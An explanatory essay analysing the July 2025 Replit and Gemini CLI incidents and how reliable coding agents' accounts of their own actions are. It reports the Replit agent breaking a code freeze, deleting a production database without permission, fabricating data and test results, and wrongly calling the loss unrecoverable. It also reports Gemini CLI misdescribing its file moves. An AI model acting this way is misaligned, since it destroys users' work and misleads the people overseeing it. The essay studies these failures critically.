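# The 2025 Replit and Gemini CLI data losses and the agents' own accounts of them

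## What can a coding agent know about its own actions?

In July 2025, two people reported within days of each other that AI coding tools had destroyed their data. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business-software community, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a platform for making and running software, when the agent deleted the application's live database. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, he reported that it had permanently deleted his files after a failed attempt to create a folder.

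Both tools are coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands and change databases. Many people use them for vibe coding, which means making software by describing it in ordinary language and reading little or none of the code. Someone who works this way learns what happened to a project mainly from the agent's self-account, meaning anything the agent says about what it did, why, or what can be undone. Both agents said the loss was permanent. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first, but he later got his data back. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew by then, he "would have challenged" the agent's account. How far to trust a self-account depends on what information the agent had when it wrote it.

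### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text, so a second program has to act on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail, but all share the same basic cycle.

The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn. The turn ends when the model outputs a message with no tool call, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for." The program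 then shows the message to the user and waits, and the basic cycle includes no step that compares the message with the files.

A model's context window is the text available to it when it generates its next output. Codex resends the conversation with each query, including earlier messages and tool results, which gives the model access to what it did earlier. The window has a maximum size, so when a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model. An agent describing an early command late in a long session may therefore be relying on a summary rather than the command's output.

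An agent's knowledge of its own actions therefore depends heavily on what the program puts into the context window after each command. Gemini CLI's shell tool, which runs commands, returns each command's ordinary output, its error output and its exit status, a number the command returns when it ends, with zero normally meaning success. The tool's documentation page, *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, advises checking the error fields and the exit status to find out whether a command worked.

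Even so, the information can be incomplete. When a command runs in the background, the tool returns before the command's outcome is known. Very large outputs may be cut short before they reach the model, according to Google's *Execute shell commands*. Bugs can remove more. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's case, reproduced on the site frontpage, a programmer posting as gpm described seeing agents that did not know whether a terminal command had failed, and command output so truncated that it was useless. An exit status of zero means only that the command ended without reporting an error, so a script that copies the wrong folder can still return zero.

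### How a false "Done" arises

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a folder called "archive". The model writes the command and the program runs it, but the command fails because the agent lacks permission to write in that location. The exit status is 1, and the error output reads "permission denied". If the program passes only the ordinary output back to the model, the model receives empty output, which is also what it would usually receive if the command had succeeded. It then tells the user that the task is done.

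That message is false, but the model could not have known this from its context window. On the next turn, the program sends back the whole history, including "Done", so the model goes on to plan file moves into a folder that does not exist.

In another version of the folder story, the error and the exit status do reach the model's context window, but the model writes "Done" anyway. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behavior, labels this a "state false report" and gives the example of an email tool that returns a sending failure while the agent tells the user that the email went out. Its rules call for judging the action and the later report separately, which also makes sense for the July 2025 cases. A reader needs the full transcript to tell the two versions of the folder story apart, because the chat message alone doesn't show whether the error reached the model.

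Neither version requires an intent to deceive. A false statement made without that intent is usually called confabulation, a term from the study of memory disorders, where patients confidently recall things that never happened without meaning to mislead anyone. For an agent, it means a plausible statement produced without knowing whether it is true. The second version is the worse failure because the agent had the evidence and contradicted it, but a model can disregard text in its context window without intending to deceive. Calling a statement confabulation means that it can be explained without intent, which does not prove that intent was absent.

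Experiments with deliberately broken tools suggest that agents are much more likely to recognize a failure when it is visible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which covered six models and 1,920 trials, agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error and 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the proper format. Agents also reported nonexistent problems at a baseline rate of 26.8%, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in confident fabrication. The rate rose as high as 38% when tools returned partial data, but agents tended to report the failure honestly after an outright denial by the tool.

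Even a visible warning does not always stop an agent from giving a wrong answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), many agents mentioned a warning about a suspect result and reported lower confidence, but still gave a number by default. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that adding one sentence naming a failure state reduced dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. Some apparent dishonesty therefore comes from models having no accepted way to report a failure. These 2026 benchmark results make the folder story plausible, but they cannot be used to calculate the odds for two particular sessions in July 2025.

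### Action reports

The folder story concerns an action report, the part of a self-account that states what the agent did, such as "I moved the files". An agent is best placed to get this part right because the evidence can be in its context window. Command output can support the claim that the agent ran the move command and got no error, but confirming that the files are in the new folder takes one more command to look there afterwards.

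Agents often claim more than their evidence supports. Of the unfaithful claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and reported "Done". It had taken all of those steps, but it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user's request concerned a different branch in a contributor's copy, so the agent had not done what the user wanted.

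Asking the agent to check itself does not reliably help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature worked end to end. The developer's next message reported an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

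Errors in agents' action reports seem to lean toward overstating success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine reports that the record did not support were claims of completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they fit the folder story, where reporting success is the default. An agent's admissions can still be partly wrong. For example, an agent can correctly report that it deleted a database but wrongly add that the database can't be recovered.

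### Recoverability claims

A recoverability claim is a claim about whether lost data can be restored. The output of the command that did the damage provides little evidence for or against such a claim. Understanding which evidence is relevant requires some background on databases.

Software teams normally keep a development database, which is a copy for testing, separate from the production database that a live application uses. Replit makes the same distinction. With separate databases, a mistaken command during testing destroys only test data. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's project had a single database for both purposes.

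Teams also use a code freeze, an instruction not to change the software for a time, which may or may not be backed by a technical lock. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr wrote that enforcing it was impossible within Replit's architecture. An instruction to an agent is text in the context window, and the program will still run a forbidden command if the model writes one. A lock restricts the program itself. Google, for example, lets users of Gemini CLI list commands that the shell tool must refuse to run, such as the one that deletes files, though it warns that an older version of this list is easy to bypass. Without a lock, an agent's assurance that it will respect a freeze is a prediction about its own future output.

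The remaining safeguard is a saved copy. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* compares a checkpoint, which is a saved earlier state of a project, to a save point in a video game. A rollback returns the project to that state. Soto (2025) explained the mechanism in *Replit App History*, written for Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, in May 2025, two months before the deletion. Neon kept a history of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. To restore a checkpoint, Replit asked Neon for a version of the database as it stood at that moment and replaced the current one with it. Under this design, emptying the current database does not erase the history from which Neon can rebuild it. A rollback also discards everything done since the checkpoint.

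The obvious first way to check a claim about whether data can be recovered is to read the product's documentation. The Stack quoted Replit's quick-start guide, according to which a rollback reversed "any database changes" along with the code. If SaaStr is right that Replit's agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, the agent could not make this check. A model without that access can still write a fluent sentence about what the platform can do, based on what is true of databases in general. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counted 204 cases in which an agent misrepresented its own tools or capabilities and 679 in which it misrepresented its actions.

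Documentation also has limits, because it describes a product in general and products change. Replit's current rollback includes the database only if the user selects it. A production database needs a separate point-in-time restore, for which Replit keeps between 7 and 28 days of history, depending on the plan. Only an attempt to restore the data can settle whether it is recoverable in a particular case, and a failed attempt rules out only the method used. On a personal computer, an agent that can search only its project folder can establish that files are missing from that folder, but it cannot establish that the loss is irreversible without also checking the rest of the disk and every backup.

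### Motive statements

A motive statement gives a reason or a state of mind. For example, Replit's agent said that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. A log could confirm that the queries returned nothing, but no command output or exit status would show whether the agent panicked.

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the program sends the model the conversation so far, with the question at the end, and the model writes an answer. The only material in the transcript that bears on motive is the agent's own earlier text, such as a plan it wrote before it ran the command. Codex, for example, keeps the model's reasoning in the prompt for later queries. If the earlier text and the later explanation both mention empty tables, that consistency is some evidence for the explanation. It is better than having no earlier trace, but limited because the same model wrote both.

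Programmers in the Hacker News thread disagreed about whether it is worth asking a model why it did something. One held that a model can only play the part of a person answering the question. The programmer posting as gpm replied that the model can at least reread the context window, which is often very long and which some tools hide from the user, and can guess what went wrong faster than a person could. This is a fair reason to ask, but the answer is still a guess from the record, which an outside reader could also make. Another participant suggested writing a false history, presenting it to the model as its own, and asking why it did those things. By that user's account, the model still gives reasons, such as having wanted to see whether the user was paying attention.

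## What happened to the Replit database, and what did the agent say?

Most of the public evidence about the Replit deletion comes from Lemkin. He wrote about the project on X and on SaaStr's blog while it was going on, and he posted screenshots of his exchanges with the agent rather than server logs. The Stack pointed out that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. The deletion itself has better support, because Replit could check its own systems and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a July 20 post that the agent had deleted data from the production database (reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, 2025).

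Published accounts differ by a day on the dates of several events. Lemkin numbered the days in his posts on X. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his Day 4 to July 13 and his Day 8 to July 17, so Day 1 was July 10. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), which goes through the posts day by day, gives the same start date.

### The first week

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates Lemkin's first blog post about Replit to July 12. In that post, SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future, But Roll Your Own?*, he described building a rough prototype in a few hours and then starting a second project he hoped to sell. He had spent two and a half days and $200 on it, which fits a start on July 10, and he thought it was 5% to 10% finished. According to Rebholz, Lemkin spent about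 80% of his time testing, clicking through the app to look for bugs. He did not write code, so he had to ask the agent for every fix.

Gil reported in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by Day 4 the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs, producing fake reports, adding invented people to the system and overwriting the company's database with fake entries. It had also built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. Rebholz found another complaint about made-up data on July 14. The next day Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to protect his progress.

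He was still enthusiastic on Day 7, when he wrote on SaaStr's blog that Replit was the most addictive app he had used, at least since childhood. His first three and a half days had cost $607.70 on top of a $25 monthly plan, and the previous day alone had added more than $200. He expected to spend about $8,000 a month and thought he had a 50% chance of finishing a commercial app without a developer. The Register dates this post to July 17, but Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible* quotes the same opening from a tweet on July 16, which was Day 7. Other dates in The Register's article are also a day late, as they would be for someone reading X in a time zone well ahead of California's.

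Also on July 16, by Rebholz's reading, the agent admitted that it had made up test results. It had written fixed values into the code where the test needed actual data. It called itself "lazy and deceptive", but neither Rebholz nor Gil reports the question that prompted this.

On July 17, Lemkin complained more sharply, writing that the agent had been deceptive all day, had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and had lied about a unit test (an automatic check of one small piece of code). According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, one fake report described almost all systems as working. Lemkin had the agent write an apology email that day, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says he found lies or half-truths in that too.

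### The evening of July 17

The agent deleted the production database that evening. In his "Day 9" post, which LatestLY shows with the date July 18, Lemkin wrote that the core pages were much better by the end of the previous day, and that the deletion came after that.

The link to another of Lemkin's posts helps narrow down when the deletion happened. Every post on X has an ID number that encodes when it was posted. The Hacker News submission *Replit AI deletes entire database during code freeze, then lies about it*, by FiddlerClamp, linked to Lemkin's post about the deletion, and the ID in that link corresponds to 9:48 p.m. on July 17 in California. That was 4:48 a.m. on July 18 in UTC, which may be why the AI Incident Database dates the incident to July 18. Rebholz says Lemkin was working past midnight, which would be right on the US East Coast but not in Palo Alto, where SaaStr is based.

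Lemkin does not seem to have been watching when the agent deleted his database. In one of his first reactions on X, he wrote that if Replit had deleted it "between my last session and now", there would be "hell to pay". *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, quotes an article describing how he told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find the records gone. None of these accounts gives the time the agent ran the command.

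### What Lemkin asked and what the agent answered

PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* transcribes the screenshots most fully. Tom's Hardware and heise supply some of the questions and the order of the exchange. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* preserves the opening of one important reply.

| What Lemkin had just asked | What the agent answered | Source |
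|---|---|---|
| Not reported | The system had worked when he last logged in, but "the database appears empty", so something must have cleared the data since | PC Gamer |
| Exact words not reported; the reply begins by acknowledging that he objected to database changes without permission | It had violated his written instruction to make no more changes, and had run `npm run db:push` because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty | Hackaday, heise online |
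| "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" | Yes, in almost the same words | Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer |
| Why it happened | It saw empty queries, "panicked instead of thinking", ignored his instruction, ran a destructive command and destroyed months of his work | Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer |
| Whether a rollback was possible | No, because the command had dropped the existing tables and put empty ones in their place; there were no automatic backups either | PC Gamer, heise online |
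| To rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale | 95 | The Register, Tom's Hardware |

According to heise, the message about the empty database came first, followed by the admission about the written instruction, the "Yes", and later the answer about rollback. It is less clear where the list of reasons and the severity rating fit in this order.

The agent's account changed a lot once Lemkin objected. Its message about the empty database mentioned nothing the agent had done, and the full confession came only after he had complained about unapproved changes. His question about the deletion then contained nearly everything the agent went on to confirm, including the freeze and the lack of permission, so its confirmation adds little evidence, even if it is true.

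The name of the command is more useful because someone with Replit's logs could check it. But `npm run` starts a script that the project defines, so the name alone doesn't establish what the script did to the tables. The agent said that the command destroyed the data, but also that the database looked empty before it ran the command. If the tables were already empty, something else had emptied them. Otherwise, the queries came back empty for some other reason, and the command may well have done the damage. The published screenshots don't show which happened, and Masad's post, which blames the agent, doesn't name a command.

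The agent used the word "panicked" in at least two replies. In heise's ordering of events, it first did so when answering the complaint, before Lemkin had confirmed the scale of the deletion. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent said it "panicked instead of thinking" when Lemkin asked for its reasons.

Some of what the agent said about the damage was wrong or exaggerated. It wrote that the catastrophe was worse than initially thought, that business operations were "completely down", and that all personal data was permanently lost, but the data was later recovered. The agent also said it had destroyed months of work, but the project was eight days old. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* describes the executive records as months of data curation by SaaStr, so "months" could be accurate for the records but not for the app.

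The agent's score of 95 is even weaker evidence of the damage. Lemkin had asked for a number, and the agent had already called its own conduct "catastrophic". No published account defines what the scale measured, so the score is no more a measurement of the damage than that word was.

The Stack reported that Lemkin used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two Anthropic models, while heise wrote that he had apparently switched to Sonnet 4 before the deletion for cost and performance reasons.

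The screenshots are a better guide to the agent's wording than Lemkin's later retelling. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he gives what he calls the agent's exact message, which opens with "JFC". Lemkin uses that abbreviation in his own posts on X, and the message as a whole matches none of the replies that the press transcribed. He also says that he had spent a month on the project before the deletion and that thousands of entries were gone, but he doesn't mention that he got them back.

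### The rollback and the next freeze

Lemkin reported the recovery in a post that LatestLY dates to July 18. The agent had assured him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of this one, but he wrote that "the rollback did work". The Register dates the post to July 19, but its other dates also run late. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* also says the rollback succeeded the day after the deletion, so the data was probably missing for about a day at most.

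Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Gil and Fortune credit Lemkin, while the article quoted in the Alicante blog post says Replit recovered it. Lemkin's post says only that the rollback worked.

Lemkin went back to building, with less enthusiasm. He wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit, and added that seconds after he posted this, the agent violated the freeze again in their first exchange of the day. The Register dates this to July 20, but it may have been July 19 in California, given the lag in the site's other dates. The Register does not say what the agent changed, so Lemkin's word is the only evidence of this violation. He also found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database, and he concluded that the service was not ready for nontechnical people who wanted to sell software.

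### What the database held

SaaStr's count of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies matches the agent's list of losses, including the plus sign. SaaStr owned the data and could have counted the records itself, but it may have repeated the agent's numbers.

The app was meant to match founders with executives using SaaStr's contacts. According to heise, Lemkin put the loss in perspective by explaining that the app was a demo, though its data was real. The Stack also thought "production" was too grand a word for a quickly built pet project. The agent's claim of a "business-critical system failure" therefore looks exaggerated, and no published account identifies a customer who lost service.

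The project's production database was its only one, and heise says it also served for previews, so any command the agent ran while testing could reach the real contacts. SaaStr wrote that it "never thought" the preview and development databases would be the same.

Heise also reported that Lemkin had lost about 100 hours of working time. According to SaaStr, he had spent 100 hours building before the deletion. Since the rollback worked, the deletion probably didn't erase 100 hours of work. He later wrote the project off as too complicated to debug or secure, so the hours may still have been wasted.

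### When the fictional people appeared

In a video on LinkedIn, Lemkin said that the agent had also created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. Several reports conflate this with the deletion. For example, SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says the agent deleted the database and then fabricated reports and user data to cover up the incident.

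The dated posts suggest that the agent began fabricating data before it deleted the database. Gil and Rebholz both report that it was inventing people by July 13, four days before the deletion. Lemkin's July 17 complaint about fake data that covered up "bugs and issues" described the day's work before he found the database empty. The fabrication was a serious fault, but as far as Lemkin described its purpose, it was meant to make a broken app look as if it worked.

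No published account gives a date for the agent's 4,000 fictional people. In the same video, Lemkin mentioned "a weekend of vibe hacking", which could mean July 12 and 13, when the invented people first came up, or the weekend after the deletion. The agent's list of losses adds up to about 2,400 records, too few to include 4,000 fictional ones. If that list was complete, the fictional people were in a separate database, Lemkin had already removed them, or the agent made them later. The agent most likely made them before the deletion, but the evidence for this is indirect.

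It is also unclear what Lemkin was warning against when, by his account, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr connects the warnings with changes during the code freeze. The Register mentions the fictional people and then immediately quotes him saying that he told the agent eleven times "not to do this", so the warnings may have been about fake data.

Lemkin did accuse the agent of concealing the deletion itself, writing that it "hid and lied about it". Two of the agent's statements in the screenshots could fit that charge even if no fictional records were involved. It said that something had cleared the data, without mentioning its own part, and it claimed that a rollback was impossible.

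## What happened to the files that Gemini CLI said it had moved?

Gupta eventually found his files in the top-level folder of his C: drive. He reported this in a comment on issue 4586, the bug report he had filed with the Gemini CLI project on GitHub. The last post in the Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces quotes the comment. Gupta apologized for the alarm about deleted files and said the bug was "obviously not nearly as severe". In the quoted text, he didn't say whether every file was there and intact, but he no longer described any as lost.

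By then he had published a page titled *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) dates the page to July 25. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025) dates the incident to July 21. Gupta explained in detail on his page how each file had overwritten the one before it, and news reports repeated his explanation. But overwritten files could not have turned up on the C: drive.

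The fullest record of the session is a transcript attached to the issue. The AI Incident Database describes this transcript as a purported record of the "full powershell conversation". Several programmers in the Hacker News thread appear to have read it or the excerpts on Gupta's page. Their quotations and the press reports are enough to reconstruct most of the session.

### From the request to the missing folder

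Gupta was testing Gemini CLI against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) identifies him as a product lead at Cyware, a cybersecurity firm, and quotes him as saying he was not a developer. He had set up a separate test folder called `claude-code-experiments`, apparently on his desktop. He started Gemini CLI there and asked it to rename the folder to "AI CLI experiments" and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project".

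WinBuzzer takes this to mean that the new project folder should go inside the renamed one. This seems like the natural reading, because "AI CLI experiments" is a general name and the existing files would be one project among several.

The agent replied that it couldn't rename the directory it was in, so it would instead create the destination folder and then move the files. The command for the first step was `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The `mkdir` command creates a folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up, so this should have put the new folder on the desktop, next to the experiments folder.

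As WinBuzzer read the request, this was the wrong place for the new folder. It also made the task depend on a location outside the project folder. A programmer posting as pmxi blamed Gupta for this, arguing that people should use such tools only to change files inside the folder where they start them. Renaming the working folder does break that rule, but the agent could have moved the files without breaking it by creating the new folder inside the existing one.

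According to another programmer, posting as Ukv, `mkdir` gave no error, and in the classic Windows command prompt it prints nothing when it succeeds.

The agent then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk is a wildcard for every file in the current folder. It doesn't include subfolders, as the commenter clippyplz pointed out, and the agent seems to have discovered this when it next listed the project folder. Only subfolders were left, according to another commenter, daxfohl. The agent moved these with separate commands and treated all the moves as successful.

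Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which summarizes Mashable's article, says that several searches failed. According to WinBuzzer, he also asked the agent to reverse what it had done, and that failed too. A commenter posting as llm_nerd thought the agent had lost track of the location and was looking for the new folder inside the current folder instead of one level up. This is hard to check because none of the published excerpts includes the commands the agent used to try to reverse the moves.

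### The final admission

The agent began its last message with "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and wrote that a review of the commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". It then made several claims that can be checked against where the files turned up.

The first was that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". This was probably wrong, since the files did leave the project folder, and moving them most likely required a destination folder.

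The agent also said that it had "misinterpreted" the move commands as successful. This confession was mostly wrong, since its earlier report of success had been mostly right. The commands did move the files, although not to where the agent had told Gupta to expect them.

Gemini CLI then said, accurately, that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It added that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty.

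The agent then said that it had lost the user's data and that the failure was "irreversible". Its earlier sentences don't show that the loss was irreversible, because they leave open that the files might be safe elsewhere on the computer.

The admission doesn't mention overwriting at all. That idea came from the analysis on Gupta's page.

### Gupta's explanation

Gupta argued that `mkdir` had "almost certainly failed" and that the agent had wrongly assumed it succeeded. According to Gupta, when the destination folder doesn't exist, the `move` command treats the destination as a new name for the file. Windows would therefore have renamed each file in turn to "anuraag_xyz project". Each renamed file would have overwritten the previous one, leaving only the last. Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation of the `move` command.

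Before the technical part, Gupta warned readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works. He said AI had helped to analyze and write what followed, and he asked experts whether it was accurate. In his later comment on the issue, he said the analysis came from Gemini and Claude. He wrote that the analysis and the agent's own responses had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole", and that he should have searched his computer more thoroughly.

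The analysis was more certain than the agent's admission, although no published account describes anyone rerunning the commands in between. The agent had written that `mkdir` "likely" failed and that the files were in an unknown location. In the analysis, `mkdir` had "almost certainly" failed and the files no longer existed. How Gupta prompted the two models is unknown, but if he gave them the transcript, it would have included the admission, and they may have started from the agent's guess about `mkdir`.

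Commenters in the thread on frontpage objected to some of the page's reasoning about `mkdir`. A programmer posting as gwynforthewyn noted that the page blamed the command's large number of error codes. A program doesn't need to know them all; it only has to check whether the exit status is zero. According to llm_nerd, the page also criticized the agent for possibly creating the folder more than once. If the agent did create it, the folder existed by the time the agent moved the files, and the overwriting explanation fails because it depends on the folder being missing.

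### An example with three files

Suppose the project folder is on the desktop and contains three files (`a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`) and a subfolder called `old`. The agent runs the same `mkdir` command and wildcard move.

According to Gupta, `mkdir` does not create the folder, so Windows renames `a.txt` to "anuraag_xyz project". It then gives `b.txt` the same name, which overwrites the contents of `a.txt`. Renaming `c.txt` overwrites the contents of `b.txt` in the same way. One file remains, with no extension and the contents of `c.txt`.

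That file should be easy to find. Gupta's page placed it in the current folder, but the commenter crazygringo pointed out that the two dots in the path would put it one level up, on the desktop. clippyplz looked for such a file in the command output, found none, and called this "the smoking gun". It wasn't in the project folder either, if the agent was right that the folder was empty.

The subfolder `old` is another problem for this explanation. Windows can't put it inside "anuraag_xyz project" once an ordinary file has that name. According to llm_nerd, such a move fails and changes nothing, so `old` should still be in the project folder, but the agent described that folder as empty.

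Ukv and another commenter, layer8, said that a wildcard move can't overwrite files in this way. By their account, Windows stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", which would leave all three files where they started. llm_nerd claimed instead that a wildcard move creates the missing folder, which would put all three files in a new folder on the desktop. Neither account involves overwriting, but none of these commenters posted a run of the command, so their disagreement remains unresolved.

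A commenter called fireattack posted Windows output, but only for moves of a single file. When a file with the destination's name already existed, Windows prompted for confirmation before overwriting it. When the destination was a missing folder and its path ended in a backslash, Windows gave a path-not-found error and moved nothing. layer8 added that the overwrite prompt doesn't normally appear when the command runs from a batch file (a stored list of commands), and that the agent may have run its commands that way.

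The files could therefore have been overwritten in principle, but only if some program turned the wildcard into three separate commands, one for each file, and ran them without the overwrite prompt. Another commenter, HocusLocus, suggested that an agent might expand a wildcard like this itself, but the command that commenters quoted from the session was a single `move *`.

What happened to the files also depends on which shell ran the commands. llm_nerd said that the `move` command in PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, has none of the problems of the classic one. Judging by the transcript's description, Gupta started Gemini CLI from PowerShell, but the agent's own commands may have run in a different shell.

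Three commenters, magicalist, gerdesj and Scandiravian, checked the Microsoft page that Gupta cited and said it doesn't describe the behavior. magicalist later accepted that `move` can rename a file as well as move it. The analysis seems to have applied a fact about moving one file to moving many.

The table compares the main hypotheses with what Gupta and the commenters reported.

| Hypothesis | Where the three files end up | Comparison with the reports |
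|---|---|---|
| There is no folder, and each file overwrites the last | One file on the desktop, with the contents of `c.txt` | No one saw the leftover file, and Gupta found his files on the C: drive |
| There is no folder, and the move stops with an error | All three stay in the project folder | The files left the project folder |
| The folder is on the desktop | All three are in that folder | Gupta looked on the desktop and didn't find it |
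| A safety restriction turns the move into a deletion | Nowhere | Gupta found his files |
| The folder is somewhere else | All three are in that folder | This fits what Gupta found |

If Ukv and layer8 are right about the error message, the fact that the files left their original folder is evidence that the destination folder existed. Ukv and daxfohl both reached this conclusion from the transcript without knowing where the files were. Because a `move` command was unlikely to have deleted the files, daxfohl argued that they had to be somewhere other than the desktop, and correctly suggested the "root folder" as a possibility.

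### Could a sandbox have caused it?

daxfohl suggested that a restriction might have made Gemini CLI delete the files instead of moving them out. In a later comment, gwynforthewyn wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the parent folder was outside the tool's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can reach. Both suspicions were reasonable because, by clippyplz's account, the agent insisted throughout the session that it could see and interact only with the project folder.

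Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI*, an analysis of a later version, lists three built-in sandbox mechanisms: macOS Seatbelt, which is for Apple computers, and Docker and Podman, which run programs in containers (isolated environments with their own file systems). Gupta was using Windows, which leaves only the containers. A container for a tool like this normally runs Linux, where an agent would use different commands and write paths with forward slashes, and it normally has no access to the root of the user's C: drive. This evidence is indirect because it comes from a later version, but together with the location of the files, it makes a sandbox an unlikely cause.

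The agent's statement about its limits may have been true of the tools it used to read and list files. But its shell commands reached outside the project folder, since they put files on the C: drive, so they could probably have listed the files there too. The agent apparently used the shell to move files out of the project folder, then tried to find them with tools that couldn't look outside it.

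### How the files could have reached the C: drive

It is still unclear why a path that should have led to the desktop led to the root of the drive. The wildcard matched the right files, so the command was running in the project folder, or at least in something that behaved like it, and only the destination was wrong.

Ukv suggested that Gemini CLI might run its commands through a link, an entry elsewhere on the disk that points to the project folder. The files would look the same through the link, but going one level up would lead to the folder containing the link. Ukv's example was a link in Gemini's program folder. For this to explain where Gupta found the files, the link would have to be in the root of the C: drive, and no one showed that such a link existed.

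A stray backslash would have the same effect. A Windows path that begins with a backslash starts at the root of the current drive, and going up a level from the root stays at the root. If something had added a backslash to the front of the agent's path, `\..\anuraag_xyz project` would have meant a folder named `anuraag_xyz project` in the root of the C: drive, while the wildcard would still have meant the files in the project folder. Programs often add backslashes before quotation marks when they pass commands to other programs, and the agent's path was in quotation marks because the folder name contained a space. This explanation fits the known facts, but it is only a conjecture, and no one in the thread proposed or tested it.

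The failed reversal is harder to explain, because if the shell consistently read the path as a location on the C: drive, a command to move the files back from the same path might have worked. The failure would make sense if the agent looked inside the current folder, as llm_nerd suggested, or if the path changed again in the reversing command. The exact commands in the transcript could help to decide between these explanations.

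Gupta's comment, as quoted in the thread, also doesn't make clear whether the files were loose in the root of the drive or inside a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Under both the link and the stray backslash explanations, the files should have been in a folder, so neither explanation is complete if they were loose. Running the same commands in the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI on Windows would be the most direct test, but no one in the thread reported doing so.

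### Would a "read-after-write" check have helped?

Gupta wrote that the agent should have made a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. Here, the agent would have checked that the new folder existed before moving anything. WinBuzzer called the lack of verification the core technical failure.

The agent had a tool for listing folders, `ls`. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, included it in his list of the tools he found in Gemini CLI. If `ls` was limited to the project folder, the agent couldn't have used it to look for a folder on the desktop and would have needed a shell command, such as `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.

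Gupta assumed that a check would have found no folder and stopped the agent. But if the folder was in the root of the C: drive because the shell misread the path, `dir` could have misread it the same way and found the folder there. An agent that checked only whether the folder existed would then have moved the files to the wrong place.

The output would still have been useful, because the classic `dir` command prints the full path of the folder it lists. The agent could have compared that path with the desktop's. Even after the move, a listing of `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` under a heading that began with `C:\` would have shown the user where the files were. HocusLocus's advice to end every destination folder with a slash would have prevented the accidental renaming that Gupta's page described, but it would not have revealed that a folder was in the wrong place.

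## Does "I panicked" explain the Replit deletion?

The agent claimed that empty query results led it to run the destructive command, and that they did so by making it panic. Replit's records provide evidence about the first claim but not the second.

### What panic would predict

A person who panics acts hastily out of alarm and does something they would otherwise have avoided. If something like that happened here, the text the agent wrote just before the command might show it, for example by going straight from "the tables are empty" to a fix without checking further. With the full session, Replit could also rerun the model many times from the same point, sometimes with the empty query results and sometimes with normal rows. If the empty results caused the command, the model should often write it again after seeing them, and less often after seeing normal rows.

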